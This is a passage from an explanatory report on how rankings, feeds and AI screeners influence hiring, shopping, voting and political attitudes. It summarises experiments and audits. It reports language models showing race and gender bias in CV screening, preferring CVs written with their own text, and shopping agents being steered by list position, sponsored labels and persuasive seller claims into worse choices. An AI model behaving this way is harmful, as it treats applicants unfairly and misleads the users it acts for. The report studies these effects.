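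GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, had a 2.1 percentage point higher rate of yes answers for White names than for Black names. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

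*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 audit, found results in the opposite direction. It tested six models that anyone can download and varied the wording of the job advert. Adverts written in "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, lowered the scores of female candidates. Coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with an effect of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum).

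Both audits could be right. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the employer, job title, place and date from each advert, so the rest of its wording couldn't affect the results. They also signalled race through names, whereas the other audit stated race outright and found that this explicit label caused most of the effect. An employer can't assume that either audit's results hold for a different prompt.

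Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a second-hand account of a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a test with 35,280 generated CVs for 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

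The same thing happened with software that employers actually use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier work that pooled the vendor's data had found little sign of discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the algorithm put their group at a disadvantage large enough to count as adverse impact under US employment law.

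Gaps of two or three points can't be compared directly with the 74% in the American experiment, whose moderate bias came from real models, because the two figures measure different things. A model that answers yes or no can say yes to both people in a pair, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two alike in 94% of cases, but a ranking has to put one of them higher. If a cut-off falls between two equally good candidates, even a slight preference can decide which of them gets an interview.

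Screening tools can also make errors unrelated to race or gender. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated shortlisting four of ten candidates for interview. Half the CVs had a summary written by a person, and half had one written by the same language model that screened them. Candidates with the model's own text were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) tested two commercial recruitment platforms and found that identical CVs could get different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, even when they lacked obvious information.

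### Whether reviewers correct the ranking

The best evidence that rankers can shape hiring outcomes comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown the recruiters 100 recommended candidates. They can use or ignore this list, and they can still search the whole database.

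In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these vacancies. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. Where recruiters looked at the AI's list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The candidates recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. Where recruiters skipped the list and only searched, the ratio was 0.81.

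Recruiters therefore reduced the skew, most of all when they could look beyond the AI's list. The search results hid names and photos, so recruiters may have done this by judging experience differently from the AI, without trying to choose more women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list improved the later searches. But recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the effect. The ratio also compares women and men across all the CVs online, not just those suited to each job. If Jobindex had more vacancies in male-dominated trades, the ratio would be below 1 even if selection were perfectly fair.

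A Jobindex recruiter who distrusts the list has another way to find people. Under the municipality's cut-off, staff have none.

### Candidates whom no reviewer sees

A candidate can miss out because reviewers defer to the AI's ranking or because they never see the candidate at all, and these problems need different remedies. If reviewers defer too much, an employer can give them more time or have them score candidates before they see the ranking. These changes don't help candidates below a cut-off. To help them, the employer has to lower the cut-off, improve the ranking, or let reviewers search among the candidates the cut-off removed.

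Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That figure probably understates how many candidates go unseen, because a long ranking can work like a cut-off when nobody reads to the end. Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. In the municipality's ranking design, if people at the meeting stop discussing candidates after 30th place, the rest also go unseen, even though the rules allow the meeting to choose them.

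People also overlooked good candidates before AI, so a fair test compares an AI screen with the one it replaces. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in technical hiring in which AI interviews gave employers extra information for choosing finalists. Finalists chosen with that information passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. The AI's ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose CVs contain little information. For them, an AI screen could improve on a person skimming CVs. The pass rate shows that the shortlist got better, but it covers only people who reached the final interview, so it doesn't measure how many good candidates the AI turned away.

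An applicant whom one employer overlooks can normally apply to another, which limits the damage from one employer's bad screening. That protection weakens when many employers buy their screening from the same company. In the data from 156 employers, Bommasani and colleagues found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

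## Search results and social media feeds ranked for people

Hotel websites, search engines and social media feeds also rank options before a person makes the final choice. A low position is less drastic than a hiring cut-off, because people can still find the hotel or post if they scroll far enough. In experiments that randomised the order of a list or the type of feed, the ranking strongly affected what people looked at. It usually had less effect on what they bought or believed, and sometimes had none.

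### Why clicks alone cannot show a position effect

A good ranker puts the best items first, which makes its influence hard to measure. Suppose the first hotel on a page gets 12 clicks from every 100 visitors and the tenth gets 3. The same counts could arise because visitors favor whatever is listed first or because the first hotel is cheap and central, which is why the website put it there.

Shuffling the hotels for each visitor separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. Every hotel then appears at the top about as often as in tenth place, so the hotels at each position are equally good on average, and any remaining difference in clicks comes from position. If the top place gets 9 clicks per 100 visitors after shuffling and the tenth gets 5, position accounts for about 4 of the 9 extra clicks the top place got before shuffling, and the quality of the hotels accounts for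 the other 5.

### Randomly ordered hotels on Expedia

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel website Expedia showed some visitors its hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 searches from that period, about a third in random order and the rest in Expedia's usual order.

When results were in random order, those near the top got many more clicks. The table compares each group of positions with position 21 and below, after adjusting for price, star rating, reviews and location.

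| Position in the random order | Extra clicks per 100 times shown | Extra bookings per 100 clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11 to 15 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

On average, a hotel got a click about 4% of the times it appeared, so six extra clicks per hundred is a large difference. People who opened a hotel's page were about as likely to book it whether it was near the top or bottom of the list, and the differences in booking rates are all small enough to be due to chance. Hotels near the top still sold more rooms because more people opened their pages.

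Under Expedia's usual order, people were also more likely to book a high-ranked hotel after opening its page, because Expedia had put the hotels that suited people best at the top. The results from the random order show that a high position doesn't itself improve people's opinion of a hotel they have already inspected. An analyst with only the records from the usual order might conclude that it does.

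Ursu also investigated why people click near the top. Looking further down takes effort, but travellers might also assume that the website lists its best hotels first. On most pages, Expedia reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 for adverts that offered an unnamed hotel at a discount. Such an advert pushes the next hotel one place down the page without changing its rank among the hotels, so it gives travellers no reason to think worse of that hotel. Hotels that an advert had pushed down still got fewer clicks, which points to effort as the cause. (An AI agent that reads the whole page at once may respond to position for other reasons.)

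The average position effect was equivalent to $2.64 in Ursu's dissertation and $1.92 in the journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018). Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered results, were as high as $35.

A ranker can help people even when position has only a modest effect. In a simulation, Ursu ordered the hotels by their estimated value to travellers. This nearly doubled travellers' benefit, a gain worth $28.69 on average, and at least 40% of the gain came from less searching. Bookings rose by at least 2.55%, so the website would have gained too.

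Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out visitors who saw a poor list and left straight away. These visitors may be among the people a bad ranking affects most. Expedia also oversampled searches that ended in a booking, which makes the overall booking rate meaningless, although comparisons between positions should still hold.

*Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined data from about a million sessions on another travel website, Travelocity, with randomised experiments. It found that a low position hurt higher-class hotels more than others.

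### Search rankings and voting preferences

A hotel's page contains most of what a traveller needs to know about the hotel, which may be why its position in the search results stops mattering once the traveller opens it. But in a search about a political candidate, each page is only one piece of evidence, and people who stop after a few results form their opinion from the pages ranked highest. A ranker can then change their final judgment by changing which pages they read.

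*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they preferred, then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and stated their preference again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but randomly assigned groups saw them in different orders. One group's results began with pages favouring one candidate, another's began with pages favouring a rival, and a control group's were mixed.

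Biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers disguised the bias, for example by placing a page that favoured the other candidate among the top results. Participants in those versions showed no awareness of the bias.

The 20% is a relative increase, so if 50 out of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate before searching, 60 do afterwards. Epstein and Robertson use such figures to calculate how close an election would have to be for a biased ranking to decide it. Suppose undecided voters with internet access make up 10% of the electorate and split evenly between two candidates. If they all use the biased search engine, the favoured candidate's votes from this group rise from 5% to 6% of the electorate and the rival's fall from 5% to 4%. The ranking could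 therefore reverse a result with a margin of less than two percentage points.

The main objection is that a session on a mock search engine is very different from an election campaign. The American participants judged candidates from an Australian election, and most knew little about them. They had one source of information and stated their preference shortly after using it. Voters in a real campaign hear from rival candidates, journalists and friends for months, and any of these could undo the effect of one search.

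The fifth experiment partly answers this objection, since it tested eligible voters in India during the 2014 national election, just before the final votes were cast. But the researchers still supplied the search engine and recorded what people said they would do, so the experiment does not show how many votes changed.

Epstein writes in ProMarket that randomised experiments by his team have included more than 10,000 people from 39 countries. Repeated results make it unlikely that the original finding was due to chance, but they are weaker evidence than replications by independent researchers, who would choose their own candidates, web pages and measures.

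In the same article, Epstein estimates that Google has probably been determining the outcome of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The experiments can't support that figure by themselves, because they measured what happens when researchers deliberately bias a ranking. For the estimate to hold, Google's results would also have to favour one side in each of those elections, and the effect would have to last until people voted.

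### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Most social media platforms rank posts largely by how likely a user is to click, like, share or keep watching. Critics worry that this favours angry and extreme posts and makes users more hostile to their political opponents. The most obvious remedy is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this remedy on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in partnership with their owner, Meta. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of volunteers had a chronological feed and the others kept the usual algorithm. Around 40,000 volunteers took part, according to a news story, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

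*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked feed, and sources from the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

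After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election, turnout, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Two related experiments on Facebook also found no measurable change in polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds for three months, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Andrew Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that ranking and reshares substantially shape people's experience of the platforms, but that there was limited evidence that they affect people's political attitudes or their behaviour elsewhere.

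### Meta's emergency ranking changes

During the experiment, Meta made emergency changes to the Facebook algorithm after the election on 3 November to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes, none of which Guess and colleagues reported.

Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which means it was more than two thirds higher in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the gap between the feeds.

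Untrustworthy content's share of the algorithmic feed was 0.59 times its share of the chronological feed, a reduction of 41%. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ratio without them would have been roughly 0.59 / 0.76, or 0.78, a reduction of about 22%. The correction should be smaller than this because the changes came almost six weeks into a 13-week experiment. But a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of their effect, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. On these figures, the usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the experiment reported.

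The dispute also matters for the results on attitudes. For about half its length, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so it cannot show with confidence what would have happened with Facebook's ordinary one. Counterfactual influence depends on a stated reference, and one of the two rankers changed partway through the experiment.

There is also a dispute over whether Meta should have said more. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the collaboration's outside evaluator, said Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but the researchers did not discuss them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes, and they call for consistent disclosure, which laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act could support.

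### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment took people off an algorithm that most of them had used for years, so it could not show how the algorithm had affected them when they first started using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching people both onto and off the algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation.

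In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so each group included some people who had to switch feeds and others who kept the one they already used.

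The table shows how people who switched differed from those who stayed on the same feed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
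| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A lack of data does not explain the difference, because the group that started with the algorithm on was about three times larger than the group that started with it off. Neither switch measurably changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

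Switching on the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political opinions. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but that these appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

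The researchers also compared the posts each feed would show the same person. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Some of those who switched to the algorithm saw posts by conservative activists and started following them. The researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds would now be nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users still follow those activists after switching the algorithm off, so they keep seeing the activists' posts in a chronological feed.

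This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two halves of the experiment involved different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree. Reweighting the sample for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as how much control they like to have over what they read. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

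The political direction of the effect may be specific to X, since a platform whose algorithm promoted different accounts could move opinions the other way or not at all. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and the experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

### Why large changes in a feed can leave opinions alone

A ranker can change a large part of a feed without changing much of its political content. Iyer reports that posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of all posts on X as political. Their definition was broader, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but X's feed clearly had more opportunity to influence political opinions.

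Facebook's chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, less uncivil content and fewer posts from either political side. Some of these changes might increase hostility and others reduce it, so an average effect near zero could mean that none of them mattered or that they cancelled out.

Some opinions also change more easily than others. Most people have supported the same party for years, and seven weeks of different posts are unlikely to change that. Opinions about a new criminal investigation or a foreign war are less settled. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions on both, which may be why they found an effect and the Meta experiment, which focused on polarisation and political participation, did not.

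Finally, these experiments changed individual users' feeds and left everyone else's unchanged. Volunteers with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared, and the people who wrote those posts had learned which posts the algorithm ranks highly. Switching the whole platform to a different ranker could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the experiments measured.

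### Changing what the ranker optimises

A chronological feed still ranks posts, but by time, which favours accounts that post often. Switching to one also removes everything useful that the algorithm did, such as demoting untrustworthy sources. An experiment that compares chronological and algorithmic feeds can show which of two existing rankers is better, but it reveals little about what a ranker with a better target could do.

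Search and feed rankers usually target engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten types of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well Twitter's engagement-based ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American users, mixed them together, and asked the users about each one.

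The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the chronological tweets. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter had found in tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets it was increasing engagement with content that users said they valued less. That fits the definition of misalignment, at least if people's stated wishes are the right standard.

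*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that both rewarded engagement and personalised the results led people to consume more ideologically extreme content.

Ranking by what users say they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new ranking removed tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. The study had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with more posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

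Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, measured how a new ranking rule changed people's feelings. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's algorithmic feed and sent it to a language model, which looked for eight signs of hostility to political opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension left the feed unchanged for the first three days, then reranked it for seven days by moving posts that showed at least four of the signs.

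One experiment cut people's exposure to these posts by 91% by moving them far down the feed. The day after it ended, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. A second experiment raised exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of change in American polarisation. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees, so the true effects could be much smaller. *Science* published the final version in 2025, and Northeastern Global News gives its result as about two points in each direction.

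Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation on the same platform, even though their experiment lasted much longer. The results probably differ because Gauthier and colleagues switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, which alters thousands of posts of every kind, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, about 11% of the average feed. Piccardi's team also admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, so their results may not apply to users who see little politics.

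In the survey afterwards, 74% of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X. People felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the hostile posts were further down, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly.

A ten-day experiment cannot show whether the warmer feelings would last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared each platform's own ranking with five alternatives. Two promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. A third added posts that challenged political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added news from 95 credible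 sources with varied politics.

Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Two rankers had significant effects on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of current events.

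These effects are small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which increases the chance that one of them reached significance by luck. The results agree with the earlier experiment on X, which makes luck less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants probably still saw many posts in the usual order.

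Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new rankers, mainly because of the ranker that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Both replaced some political posts with content from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Adding posts for a good purpose can therefore displace posts that users value.

Platforms lost less user time than critics of engagement ranking might expect. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's existing algorithm was evidently not maximising the time these users spent there. If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect that to reduce polarisation further, but an experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't test this.

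## AI agents choosing products and tools from a list

An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and search. When an agent shops for someone, it makes the kind of choice that the traveller made on Expedia, while the website still controls the order of the list. Order might matter less to an agent than to a person, because an agent can read the whole page without the effort of looking further down. In experiments, some agents strongly favour certain positions and others barely respond to position. Many agents also favour particular sellers or websites wherever they appear.

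### Eight products in a grid

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes et al., 2025) describes a mock online shop called ACES, in which the researchers controlled everything on the page. The shop had eight product categories, such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, with eight real Amazon products in each. The agent received a screenshot of a category's eight products in two rows of four. The researchers prompted it to choose a product that would suit a typical person, with no other requirements.

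For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. In each one, they shuffled the products, as Expedia had done with its hotels, randomly altered their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some of them labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for estimating how much each feature contributes to a choice. It gives each product j a score U<sub>j</sub>, which adds up the contributions of its row, column, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is

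P(j) = exp(U<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(U<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(U<sub>8</sub>)]

If two products are identical except that one is directly above the other, their scores differ only by the top-row coefficient, which was 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4. The odds of the agent picking the upper product over the lower one are exp(1.224), or about 3.4 to 1. On a page of eight identical products, the top row would get 3.4 / (3.4 + 1), or 77%, of the choices, compared with 50% if position had no effect.

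The same calculation gives each column's share, which would be 25% without a position effect.

| Model | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only 11% of the time, slightly less than an even share of 12.5%. The best position for a website to sell to advertisers would therefore depend on which agent is visiting.

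The coefficients also give the price increase that would cancel out the advantage of the top row over the bottom row. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.623, so a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could multiply its price by exp(1.224 / 1.623), or 2.13, and sell equally well. That is an increase of 113%, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

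Labels also affected selection. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" label raised the chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%.

A preference for the top row does the user no harm if the products are equally good, but the agents also missed better products. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the others 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1% of the time. Position may not explain all of these mistakes, because the agents sometimes dismissed small differences as unimportant.

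### Instructions and updates

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt, and the odds in favour of the top row fell only from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The starting odds differ a little from those above because the researchers repeated the baseline in September 2025.)

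Telling the agents that the user was also price-sensitive helped more. An agent with a clear criterion has fewer near-ties that position can decide. The odds fell to about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.9 for GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash now slightly favoured the bottom row.

When the agents received the products as a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first product over an identical one in last place by 7.5 to 1, so the effect did not come from reading screenshots.

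Updates can also reverse which row a model favours. During the research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview very slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.071. The official version favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.586, or odds of 1.8 to 1. One fitness watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points after the switch, although nothing about the watch had changed.

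Newer models have superseded all three models in ACES. Its percentages describe agents of 2025 and may no longer hold, given the reversal after a single update.

### Position effects in newer models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker position effects. The experiment mainly tested whether agents copy each other's recommendations, but in one part the agents couldn't see anyone else's choices. There, 1,440 agents per model each saw 48 song titles in a random order and picked four songs whose lyrics they wanted to read. For 11 of the 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the picks were spread almost evenly over the 48 positions. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favoured early titles. People in the older experiment that this one copied had favoured early songs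 far more, probably because few wanted to look through all 48.

The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. Choosing songs also differs from shopping. Each agent had an assigned age, country and favourite genre, which gave it a reason to pick particular titles wherever they appeared in the list.

GPT-4o's preference for a position varied with the task. In the song experiment it had no clear preference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed it pairs of headphones side by side, and it picked the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rising to about 65% when little else separated the two. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents compare two product pages open in separate browser tabs. When the products had the same rating and price, GPT-4o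 was 39.5 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it had viewed that product first, possibly because it had read the second page more recently.

The 17 models that Cherep and colleagues tested also differed widely. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always picked the product it had viewed first. When ratings were equal, most of the others leaned towards the second product, while GPT-5 had no significant preference. Thirty people who judged the same pairs favoured the first product by 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have shown a much smaller position effect than they do in long lists because two products require no scrolling.

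A position effect can look large or small depending on how else the products differ. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of one of two otherwise identical products until the agent chose it only half the time. By this measure, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models and 14% for GPT-4o mini. In ACES, being in the top row offset a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4. The two tests used different models and also set different problems. An agent comparing two identical pairs of headphones can easily see that one is cheaper. An ACES agent had to weigh up eight products that differed in brand, price, rating and reviews, so the best choice was rarely obvious.

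A seller's wording influenced GPT-4o's choices much more than being listed first did. The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price, and a claim to be the best-selling model, with over 100,000 customers, offset a 21.4% higher price.

Other recent tests suggest which agents are most exposed to position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in larger ones. When models reasoned at length before answering, the position of information in the input hardly affected their performance. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that position changed the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations by only one or two percentage points. But claims about how many units a product had sold lowered accuracy in shopping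 by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested.

Long lists may still lead agents to favor items near the front. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 candidates, and most picked mainly from early in the list. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so the models were responding to the order, not to low numbers. An agent that spreads its picks evenly over 48 song titles might therefore not do so with a longer list and a harder question.

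A small model choosing quickly among near-equal options can be extremely sensitive to their position in a list. A large model that has a clear criterion and reasons before it chooses is probably less sensitive to position than a person scrolling through a long page. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that AI agents pick whatever is at the top.

### When the ranking is for sale

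Even a strong position effect does little harm if the ranker puts the best products first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market where the ranker doesn't do this, with six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and a shopping agent whose position effects matched those in ACES. Buyers' benefit was the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

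In the reference case, the platform ranked by quality and sellers did nothing to influence the agent. Affonso then let the platform and sellers learn by trial and error what earned them the most. The platform learned to rank products by how much sellers paid, the sellers learned to write descriptions that swayed the agent, and buyers' benefit fell by 37.1%. When position was the agent's only bias, buyers' benefit still fell by 29.4%.

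When the platform kept ranking by quality, letting sellers manipulate their descriptions raised buyers' benefit by 9.6%. Sellers of better products had higher profit margins in the simulation and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive wording became a sign of quality. In another test of five ranking rules, sellers' behaviour harmed buyers only under the rule that ignored quality.

That sharp threshold may depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the user of an agent with weaker position effects would lose less. But the simulation separates influence from misalignment. The agent's preference for the top of the list gave the ranker influence in every version of the market, and buyers lost out when the platform used that influence to sell places in the ranking.

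### Tools: retrieval, then selection

Agents also choose between tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or look up the weather. Large collections contain many thousands of tools, and often several do the same job. Normally, a retriever first finds a short list of tools that seem relevant to the request, and the scaffold adds their names and descriptions to the model's input. The model then selects one.

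The first stage exists partly because models can handle only a limited number of tools at once. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 handled up to 128 tools well, but that was also the most that OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service would accept in a request. Qwen3 could not fit more than 50. With a larger collection, a retriever has to choose which tools to give the model, so its recall limits what the agent can do.

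*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) tests this retrieval stage. On simple requests, retrieval made little difference when the collection contained only tools from the right field. On hard requests it became a severe bottleneck, because the retriever often failed to find the tools the task needed, and the model then chose and used tools badly. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that standard retrievers do notably worse with tools than with documents, and notes that benchmarks rarely check whether the retriever passed on a sensible number of tools.

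*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages but tests only selection. The team assembled ten groups of five tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. An unbiased model would therefore pick each tool in a group a fifth of the time.

They measured bias as the distance from that even split:

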